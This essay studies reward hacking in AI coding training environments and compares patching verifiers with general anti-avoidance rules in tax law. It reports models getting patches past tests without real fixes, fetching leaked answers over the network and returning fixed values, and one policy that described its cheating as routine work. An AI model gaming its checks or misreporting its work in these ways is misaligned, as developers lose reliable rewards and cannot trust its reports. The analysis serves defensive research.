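A language model decided which attempts in that audit were cheats, and people checked only some of its decisions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) instead compared passing solutions with the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to exploit 49 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and got a patch past the tests in 14, so the paper's first version, in June, reported an exploit rate of 28.6%. A later version compared each patch with the project's own fix, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. In three tasks, the supposed exploit was the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. The real exploits included a patch that returned one fixed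 value for every input of a certain type.

The share of hackable tasks also depends on the attacker. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the tasks on average. At the repair rate in the example, adding 500 such environments a month would leave 448 open to Sonnet 4 and 1,156 open to Sonnet 5.5. Both attackers saw part of the correct fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 32% of the tasks.

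Ordinary rollouts exploit flaws much less often than deliberate attacks do. Models reviewed 384 rewarded rollouts that Rajan sampled from a public training set and judged 9 of them (2.3%) to be wrong fixes. In two of the nine, the tests checked only unrelated changes the project had made alongside the fix, so a patch could ignore the reported bug and still pass.

The tasks in that sample came from *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which shows how quickly new environments can now be built. An automated process built 32,079 tasks from 3,617 code repositories without manual verification, and more than 120,000 others from proposed code changes. Bercovich and colleagues add that the growing market for environments pressures suppliers to deliver tasks quickly, often without searching thoroughly for exploits.

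Repairing tasks by hand is slow at this scale. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers, helped by automated audits, spent 404 hours on a benchmark of 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them. At that rate, the 32,079 tasks would take about 17,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. The repairs also left exploits behind. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the revised tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and it hacked 23.

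Automated repair is faster, but developers can overestimate how much of it works. In one of Rajan's experiments, a language model wrote new tests, and another judged that these tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks. Running the tests confirmed only one repair. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but failed repairs can greatly increase the stock of exploits. If only half of the repairs in the first example worked, μ would be 0.125 and the stock would settle at 640.

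### Old tasks with new exploits

A task can also become exploitable without anyone editing it. Many software repair tasks start from an old version of a project and require the policy to fix a bug that the project's developers have since fixed. In an example from *MiMo-V2.6*, the task was to fix an import error in pytest, a program for running tests. The policy installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code. That release probably predated the task, but a task built from a recent bug can become exploitable in the same way after training begins, once the project publishes a release with the fix.

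Other policies in Xiaomi's examples downloaded the corrected file, copied the project's latest version, or read the discussion of the bug. Every new copy of the answer adds another way to get it, but these all count as one mechanism because cutting off the network blocks them all.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task, reconstructing a description of an industrial robot, for which blocking individual addresses would not have been enough. Three models found the finished description in different online repositories, so the researchers blocked all outside access. In nine new attempts, no model reached the description and one solved the task honestly.

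The software that a task depends on also changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair, although the benchmark's creators had reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits before release. Twelve of the 28 needed repair because a software package, online service or website had later changed.

Those 12 changes stopped the reference solution from working, so they are not themselves exploits. They can still encourage cheating, because when a task rejects honest work, only rollouts that cheat are rewarded. Buchanan and colleagues detect such changes by rerunning the reference solution. This check would miss an update that opened a shortcut but left the reference solution working, so the number of new exploits from updates is unknown.

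Adding a tool can undo an earlier repair. If a developer has deleted the answer from the workspace, a web browser or package installer may let the model retrieve it again. Changing the harness that connects a model to its tools can have a similar effect. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, a configuration file had a field identifying the version of the project that contained the fix. Their harness ignored that field, but another might use it and make the answer available. Buchanan and colleagues also note that systems for running tasks differ in how they separate files and control network access.

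All these changes affect environments that developers may already have checked, so this part of λ depends on the size of the whole collection. If 0.1% of 10,000 sound environments became exploitable each month, λ would rise by 10 and the settled stock by 40, even if nobody added a task. Developers can bring this part close to zero by fixing software versions, blocking the network and keeping the same harness, but the tasks then become less like current software work.

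A newer model can also change which exploits are reachable, even when the tasks stay the same. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all the models in each comparison had passed. The share of tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Only the newer model cheated on 25 of the 49 tasks, and only the older model cheated on one. The share then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Access to the network and version history may have differed between the runs, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise or fall came from the models.

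### Whether checks can keep up with tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation inevitably falls behind as agents gain tools. Their argument rests on five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- An evaluation measures fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behavior responds to the evaluation.
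- The agent has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is a positive constant.

The first four imply that an agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't measure. In the model, the agent directs part of its effort by the evaluation and the rest by what the designer values. Measured dimensions receive effort from both parts, but unmeasured ones receive it only from the second.

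The fifth axiom concerns growth in the number of tools. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and α is the share that interact in a way someone would need to check, for example when one tool's output becomes another's input. Wang and Huang assume that evaluating each dimension uses at least a fixed amount of the evaluation budget, so if that budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers must fall toward zero.

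Suppose a tenth of all pairs of tools interact and the developer can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are about 15 dimensions, one for each tool and one for each interacting pair, so 50 checks are more than enough. With 100 tools, 500 checks cover 84% of the 595 dimensions. With 1,000 tools, 5,000 checks cover only about 10% of the 50,950 dimensions.

The conclusion depends on α staying constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by arguing that if tools never interacted, there would be no advantage in combining them. That is a good reason to reject α = 0, but α could still shrink as the number of tools grows. For example, if each tool works with ten others, however many exist, then T tools have 5T interacting pairs and 6T dimensions in total, so six checks per tool are always enough.

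Which case is more realistic depends partly on how developers build the environment. If all tools can change the same files, almost any pair can interact, and the axiom is plausible. If each tool can exchange data with only a few others, the number of interactions may grow no faster than the number of tools. Developers can therefore influence the number of interactions, which the axiom takes as given.

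It is also unclear what counts as a dimension of quality. Wang and Huang accept that the number of dimensions depends on how an analyst divides up quality, but reply that their results require only that there are more dimensions than the evaluation measures. That is enough for their result about neglected effort. Their result about coverage also depends on how fast the number of dimensions grows, and dividing quality differently could change that rate.

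A single evaluator that judges the whole attempt might avoid the problem. Wang and Huang object that one score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the evaluator is. But a single score can enforce many requirements. For example, a verifier can withhold the reward unless all 100 of its tests pass, although the score then reveals little about which requirement the agent failed.

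Even if coverage does fall, that doesn't determine the number of exploit mechanisms, because an unmeasured aspect of quality may offer no easy way to cheat, and one repair may protect many aspects at once. Wang and Huang suggest testing their theory by giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unmeasured parts of its work get worse. If they did, the share of new environments with exploits would probably rise as toolsets grew, and λ would increase even if developers added the same number of tasks each month.

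### Longer tasks

Longer tasks also give a policy more chances to find an exploit. Developers patch environments to make every departure from the intended behavior unprofitable, but a policy that takes thousands of actions can depart from it in far more ways than they can foresee. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of leading the policy to an unpatched shortcut, the policy has about a 2% chance of reaching at least one in a task with 20 actions and about an 86% chance in a task with 2,000.

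More training makes exploits harder to manage because the policy searches more widely. Every attempt the developer can pay for gets scored, but only a limited amount of human judgment shows what the designer wants. A grading model trained on those judgments must guess about some unusual attempts, and the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. On this view, patching exploits must eventually fail if optimization keeps getting stronger.

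Many sequences of commands can rely on the same mechanism. Removing access to a leaked answer, for example, blocks every sequence that leads to it. Long tasks are a greater problem when their actions expose different parts of the verifier or require judgments that no existing rule covers.

Lack of information is also not the main obstacle to catching many known exploits. Almost anyone would recognize the fake xrandr program in task 1219 as cheating, but nobody had added the necessary check to the verifier. Patching could therefore prevent most cheating for a long time, even if it would fail against unlimited optimization.

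### Shared repairs and better templates

Environments often share software, so a developer may need to make far fewer repairs than there are flawed environments. KernelBench's tasks share a verifier, so repairs made for one task protected the others. Luo and colleagues found that most confirmed cheating exploited a few recurring weaknesses, especially version histories that contained the fix. The new forms of cheating they found in later models mostly fitted their existing categories.

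Shared code can spread flaws as well as repairs. Buchanan and colleagues examined 34 tasks from a collection that had converted many older benchmarks to a common format. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the tasks. Two repairs would remove these bugs from all 13, but any new task built on the unrepaired code would have the same bugs.

Shared repairs also can't fix every exploit. Bercovich and colleagues describe the exploits in their collection as specific to individual tasks, which makes them harder to patch than flaws in common software. Zhong and colleagues shared defenses only for common grading code and did not expect them to protect unrelated tasks.

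The SETA experiment by Zeng and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a better template can achieve. Separating the verifier from the agent, which a developer could do for every new environment, lowered Opus 5's attack success rate from 90% to 63% when the model could not see the verifier. Repairing the tasks individually lowered it further, to 35%. The template change stopped less than a third of the successful attacks. However, the experiment used tasks already known to be hackable, so the remaining flaws may be more common in them than in new tasks.

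*MiMo-V2.6* reports that Xiaomi built varied harnesses from one template, a minimal program with separable parts, mainly so that its models would learn skills that carry over to other harnesses. This design should also make security easier to maintain, because developers can fix a shared part once and reuse it.

### When the inflow would shrink

The number of flawed environments arriving each month is the number of new environments times the share that are flawed. If volume grows by 5% a month, that share must fall by more than 4.8% a month for λ to decline. A share that starts at 16% would have to be below 8.9% after a year.

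A single improvement to the template would not keep λ falling if volume continues to grow. Suppose 10 of the 16 percentage points come from shared grading code and 6 from tests written for individual tasks. Fixing the shared code lowers λ from 80 to 30. If volume then grows by 5% a month and nothing else improves, λ returns to 80 after about 20 months. To keep λ falling, developers must also keep improving the tests for individual tasks or reject more of the flawed tasks before training.

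Automated screening may be cheap enough for this. The fifteen-round repair experiment cost $1.45 per task. At that rate, screening 500 new environments a month would cost $725, and screening all 32,079 tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* would cost about $46,500. The bigger problem is the exploits that screening misses, as the remaining 35% success rate on SETA shows.

Some evidence suggests that newer collections of environments can be harder to hack. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have adopted an early version of the attack-and-repair loop to audit their environments, according to Zeng and colleagues. Rajan could hack only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, both after showing the attacker the tests. The earlier audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found 13 of 89 tasks hackable by the June count and 47 by the October count. The comparison doesn't establish a trend, because the earlier audit used three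 models and more attempts, while Rajan used one model with one attempt in each setting.

A developer could measure the trend by running the fixed attacker suggested earlier on a random sample of each month's new environments before repairing them. Repeating the attacks on older, unedited environments would show how many exploits come from changes in the software and information around them.

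## Closing tax loopholes one by one or by a general rule

Tax law grows every year, like a collection of training environments, and advisers search the new provisions for gaps. *Tax avoidance* means paying less tax than lawmakers intended while following the wording of the law, whereas hiding income is *evasion*, which is a crime. The wording is a proxy for what lawmakers want, much as a verifier is a proxy for what a developer wants.

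Governments can amend the rule that a tax scheme exploited, as a developer patches a verifier. They can also pass a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which denies the tax benefit of any arrangement that defeats the law's purpose, even one nobody foresaw. If general rules worked perfectly, the number of gaps in the detailed rules would hardly matter.

### Bonuses in gold, wine and carpets

British employers pay National Insurance contributions, a tax on wages. Until 1985 they owed nothing on the part of a salary above a certain limit. HMRC's *EIM12000*, a page in the UK tax authority's manual, explains that when the limit ended, employers began paying large bonuses in kind, which were exempt. An employee would receive gold bars, for example, and sell them almost immediately. This saved the employer £10,200 on a £100,000 bonus, at the contribution rate of 10.2% that The Independent mentions.

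The government first made particular assets taxable, then wider classes of assets. The dates below come mainly from ministers' statements in the record of Parliament, Hansard (1997) and Hansard (2004).

| Year | What the amendment covered | Schemes reported afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Other companies' shares, government bonds, insurance policies | Gold bullion |
| 1993 | Gold and other exchange-traded commodities | Diamonds and fine wine |
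| 1994 | Gemstones, and alcohol on which no UK duty had been paid | Antiques |
| 1995 | Any asset with trading arrangements | The employer's own shares |
| 1996 and 1998 | The employer's own shares, then any asset readily convertible into cash | More complex share schemes |
| 2003 | Employee shares in general | Shares that employees might have to forfeit |
| 2011 | Rewards routed through trusts and other third parties | Gold again, with a debt to a trust |

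HMRC's manual adds platinum sponge and oriental carpets to the list of assets. By the repair test used for reward exploits, most of these early schemes shared one mechanism, the exemption for anything other than cash. They looked like many loopholes because the first amendments listed individual assets instead of describing what they had in common. The 1998 rule described that common feature, so later schemes needed a different mechanism.

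The UK Supreme Court's *UBS AG v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2016) concerned a scheme to avoid income tax on bonuses. Parliament had rewritten the rules on employee shares in 2003, partly to close loopholes. Under the new rules, employees who might have to forfeit their shares owed no income tax on them until that risk ended. A second exemption could remove the later charge, for example if outsiders owned most of the shares of that class. In January 2004 the bank UBS paid £91.88 million for shares in a Jersey company created a few days earlier. It gave them to 426 employees in place of cash bonuses, with a condition that made forfeiture possible but unlikely. The condition soon ended, and the employees could exchange the shares for cash.

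In December 2004 a minister told Parliament that people had tried to avoid tax on at least £1.5 billion of bonuses in a single year. She said the government had learned that it could not always anticipate the avoidance industry. It would therefore close any future scheme of this kind with legislation backdated, where necessary, to the day of her announcement.

Advisers kept looking for loopholes anyway. The 2011 law was written to stop tax avoidance, and the gold scheme that followed exploited a gap in it, just as some attackers in the repair experiments exploited the patches.

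### How the UK rule decides a case

The UK's general anti-abuse rule, adopted in July 2013, applies to arrangements whose use "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions involved. Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness* test. Even when a judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the rule doesn't apply if someone else could reasonably disagree. This protects ordinary tax planning but limits the rule to fairly clear abuse.

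An independent panel gives an opinion before HMRC makes a final decision to use the rule. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2017) gave its first opinions on the new gold scheme. A company that wanted to reward its two directors with about £300,000 bought gold for them. They sold it at once and used the money to pay the gold supplier's bill on the company's behalf, so the company owed them £300,000, which they could withdraw in cash. In return, they promised to pay the same amount, adjusted for inflation, to an employee trust years later.

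The 2011 law taxed rewards of this kind, but one provision reduced the taxable amount to zero when an employee gave something in return for an asset. Unlike a neighboring provision, it did not exclude tax avoidance schemes.

The panel considered three main circumstances, and all three counted against the scheme. First, it asked whether the result fitted the purpose of the law. It compared the scheme with the most likely ordinary transaction, in which the company would pay money into the trust, the trust would lend it to the directors, and they would owe tax. Second, it looked for contrived or abnormal steps, and found no reason except tax to use gold, since cash would have left everyone in nearly the same position. Third, it asked whether the scheme exploited a shortcoming in the law, and identified the missing exclusion.

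HMRC must still prove to a tribunal that a scheme is abusive, and the tribunal must take the GAAR Advisory Panel's opinion into account. According to Ross Martin's *First opinion of GAAR Advisory Panel*, the penalty can reach 60% of the tax at stake.

In the directors' appeal, *Wired Orthodontics Limited v HMRC* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal held that the gold was pay, because the directors had received it as a reward for their work and could turn it into money. It also refused the company a tax deduction for the £300,000, since one purpose of the payment was to obtain the deduction. Having decided this, the tribunal did not consider the general rule.

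The UBS scheme had failed in a similar way. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016), the Supreme Court read the exemption in light of its purpose and decided that conditions with no business purpose did not qualify. The bankers still got a partial benefit, because the court took the conditions into account when valuing the shares. In both cases judges closed the loophole by interpreting the existing rules, so neither outcome shows what the general rule added.

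The panel's early record is also a poor guide to harder cases. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) predicted that HMRC would refer mass-marketed schemes first to establish a record of success. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) reported that two of the three further opinions published that December concerned similar gold schemes.

### Canada's longer experience

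Canada has had a general rule, section 245 of its Income Tax Act, since 1988. It involves three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit?
2. Did the benefit come from an *avoidance transaction*? Until 2024, a transaction escaped this label if its primary purpose was something genuine other than tax.
3. Did the transaction misuse or abuse the provisions that produced the benefit?

The second question left a gap in the general rule. Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* discusses a case in which Canadian Pacific borrowed in Australian dollars because a loan in a weak currency offered a tax advantage. The court held that the loan's purpose was to raise capital, so the rule did not apply. If the company had borrowed first and changed the currency afterward, the change might have counted as avoidance, although the tax benefit would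 have been the same. A taxpayer could therefore protect a tax scheme by combining it with a real business transaction. This question accounted for about 29% of the government's losses under the general rule after the Supreme Court's first decision on the rule.

*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) shows how the rule can apply when a case reaches the third question. A struggling drug research company had about $90 million in unused losses, which companies can normally deduct from later profits. The law prevents new owners from taking control of a company to use its losses in a different business. In 2008 an investment firm, Matco, obtained the equivalent of control without buying a majority of the voting shares. The company became an investment business and deducted nearly $65 million in losses and other credits.

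The Tax Court found that the main purpose was to avoid tax but that the company had not abused the law. An appeal court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's decision by seven votes to one. The transactions complied with the wording of the restriction but produced the result it was meant to prevent. According to EY, Parliament has also closed this gap with a specific amendment, so the general rule was useful mainly for transactions made before the amendment.

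Canada changed its general rule in 2024. According to Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a transaction now meets the avoidance test if saving tax was one of its main purposes, even if it also had legitimate ones. The reform also added a penalty and made a lack of economic substance relevant to whether there was abuse, though not proof of it. Most of the changes took effect on January 1, 2024, and the penalty on June 20, according to Doane Grant Thornton's *Significant changes to GAAR* (2024).

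### Australia and the United States

Australia's general rule, Part IVA of its 1936 tax act, dates from 1981. It lets the tax commissioner cancel a tax benefit if someone entered a scheme for the sole or dominant purpose of obtaining it. That purpose is judged objectively, using eight matters listed in the law, including how the parties carried out the scheme and how its form differed from its substance.

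This rule developed a gap too. To find a tax benefit, a court had to compare what happened with what would have happened without the scheme. Some taxpayers argued successfully that the scheme had saved them no tax, because the ordinary transaction would have been taxed so heavily that they would have done nothing instead. Parliament amended the rule in 2013 to exclude that argument.

In the United States, courts developed the *economic substance doctrine*, and Congress wrote it into law in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effects on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than those effects. The penalty for failing either test is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. The statute leaves it to the courts to decide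 when the doctrine is relevant.

### Whether general rules reduce avoidance

Since August 2004, promoters and some users of tax schemes in the UK have had to report them to HMRC. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) gives the number of schemes disclosed as 587 for 2004/05, 121 for the year to September 2012 and 77 for the year to September 2013. HMRC counts a scheme once even if several parties report it, so these figures are closer to a count of mechanisms than of attempts.

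The general rule can't explain the decline, because most of it happened before July 2013. Other changes are more likely causes. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* reports that HMRC had initiated 93 changes to the law since disclosure began, which suggests that early warning made specific repairs more effective. The first year's disclosures may also have included a backlog of older ideas. But HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006) says the reporting duty widened over time, which should have raised the later counts.

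Fewer reported schemes does not necessarily mean less avoidance, because many people can use one remaining loophole. The National Audit Office found no evidence that the use of contrived schemes was falling, even though HMRC believed it would defeat most of them in court. In HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes*, the number of people correctly declaring one kind of scheme rose from 550 in 2004/05 to 1,180 in 2007/08, while the number of new schemes of all kinds fell.

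Many promoters and users also failed to report fully. According to Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK*, by September 2022 HMRC had won 14 tribunal cases over unreported schemes and had used new powers to register 19 others that it suspected should have been reported. A fall in disclosures can therefore mean that schemes are better hidden, and the same can be true of a fall in detected cheating during AI training.

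Estimates of lost tax are too rough to settle the question. ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's *tax gap*, the difference between tax due and tax received, was an estimated 6.4% of tax due in 2024/25, up from 6% the year before. HMRC had first put the earlier figure at 5.3%, so the revision was larger than the change between the two years. The gap also includes evasion and mistakes, and HMRC describes its method for estimating the part due to marketed avoidance schemes as experimental.

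In audits from 1988 to March 2021, Canadian officials considered the general rule in about 1,600 cases and applied it in more than 1,300, though in about half of these it was only a fallback. Over the last six of those years they used it to assess $4.1 billion in tax, some of which courts would later reduce. The finance department says the rule also deters many aggressive plans, which is plausible but hard to measure. It admits that the rule has not ended the cycle of specific amendments and workarounds, which was one of its original aims.

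The 2024 reform may work better. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness said it was too early to judge the reform but thought its penalty would matter. Before the penalty, a taxpayer who tried a scheme and lost usually paid only the tax owed from the start, plus interest.

### Why more detailed rules can fail

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's requirements are decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit in advance. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterward what was excessive. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are usually better for situations that occur often. Standards suit rare and varied situations, because lawmakers would waste effort deciding thousands of cases in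 advance that may never arise.

David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains why detailed rules may not be best for taxes, even though millions of people pay them every year. People choose their transactions partly by how the law taxes them, so a transaction that is rare when lawmakers write a rule can become common if the rule taxes it too lightly. For example, few employers would pay anyone in platinum sponge without a tax reason. Lawmakers therefore can't safely ignore rare transactions, and trying to cover them all makes the rules ever more complicated. If lawmakers add an anti-avoidance standard, they can keep the rules simple for ordinary transactions and leave unusual ones to the courts.

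His argument applies closely to training, where a shortcut may be too rare to matter when a developer tests the verifier, but the model can later use it in most of its attempts.

The main objection to a general rule is uncertainty. Judges disagreed about Deans Knight's transactions at every stage, and the final decision came 15 years after the deal. Ding and Lubetsky (2023), *Current Cases*, includes a case note on the decision, with a heading that warns of a "results-driven" regime. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the government had not identified cases that it should have won and would have won under its proposals. The finance department's paper does discuss several defeats, including Canadian Pacific, but businesses have a fair point that a broader rule may also catch ordinary transactions.

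A general rule also gives officials more discretion, but courts limit that discretion. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* reports that a judge in a case about interest payments under a treaty between the UK and Ireland emphasized that using an advantage the law specifically grants cannot be enough to trigger an anti-abuse rule. Tribunals can also overrule the use of related powers. In *Property 118 Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a tribunal canceled the reference numbers that HMRC had given to arrangements under the disclosure regime.

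### AI that searches tax law

Governments could also try to find loopholes before advisers do. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to search tax law for avoidance strategies so that Congress or the US Treasury could close them in advance. It also suggested making AI-discovered strategies reportable to the government.

The technology was not ready. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in 2023 with an example from the group's collection of tax problems, the model answered incorrectly, as *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) recounts.

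*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested three later models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, on schemes that taxpayers had used. The models had to recognize whether a strategy worked, including versions with an added step that should make it fail. They also had to fill in a missing step, and to devise a whole strategy from the background, the goal and the relevant law. None could consistently devise a whole strategy. But an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, produced what appears to be a new strategy that works. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) presented such a result in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* as confirming their prediction that AI could find strategies from the text of the law alone, without internal government data or hand-coded rules.

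*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that uses formal versions of tax rules. It can search only the rules that someone has translated, so the researchers want to add more. Formal rules should make a strategy easier to check, but a model that reads the law directly can search far more of it.

The failures of the 2025 models are weak evidence about current ones. In SocioHack's simulated regulations, a trained model has since rediscovered many loopholes that real amendments closed. But tax advisers can use the same search as tax authorities, and a new strategy is useful to an adviser only until the authority finds it. The most important factors are who searches first and how quickly lawmakers act on a discovery.

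### A general rule for rewards

A grading model can serve as a general rule in training. It runs the tests and also checks the whole attempt to see whether the policy achieved the task's purpose. In task 1219, such a grader could reject all three tricks even if nobody had listed them, and they would then count as one mechanism.

But each way of deceiving the grader would be a new mechanism. Attackers readily found answers that scored well on medical rubrics without being good, and Tencent's policy learned to describe its cheating as routine work. A policy could also do most of a task honestly and cheat on one difficult part. A grader that looked for the main purpose of the attempt might accept it, much as the Canadian court accepted Canadian Pacific's loan.

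Developers would also have to decide how clear an exploit must be before the grader withholds the reward. Under a test like double reasonableness, the grader would withhold it only if no reasonable person could think the policy had done the task. Unusual but honest solutions would usually still earn the reward, but training would also reinforce borderline exploits. A stricter grader would catch more of these exploits but also reject more honest work.

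Courts have advantages that a grader lacks. Both sides present evidence, witnesses answer questions, and other judges can correct a mistake. The gold scheme began in October 2014, and the tribunal ruled on it in January 2023 after about two weeks of hearings. A developer could give a few rollouts that much attention, but a model would have to judge the thousands of others in each training step quickly.

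Penalties work differently as well. Suppose a scheme saves £100 in tax and the authorities defeat it with probability q. Ignoring fees and interest, a taxpayer who faces no penalty has nothing to lose by trying. With a penalty of 60%, the expected gain is

100(1 − q) − 60q,

which is positive only if q is below 62.5%. A verifier that gives zero to both confirmed cheats and honest failures resembles the system without a penalty, since a policy that would otherwise fail loses nothing by cheating. A developer could subtract 0.6 points for each confirmed cheat, which would give the same threshold of 62.5% if a success earns one point.

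Reading about a penalty can deter a taxpayer from ever trying a scheme. In AI training, a reward penalty discourages only the cheating that a model tries and a grader catches. If some cheating goes undetected, training reinforces whatever helped it avoid detection. Instructions that forbid cheating can deter a model in advance, but only partly.

Backdated legislation takes away the gains from a tax scheme that worked when people used it. In a closer counterpart from AI training, a developer can take away what a model gained from an exploit by returning to an earlier copy of the model, as Anthropic did, though someone still has to notice the exploit first.
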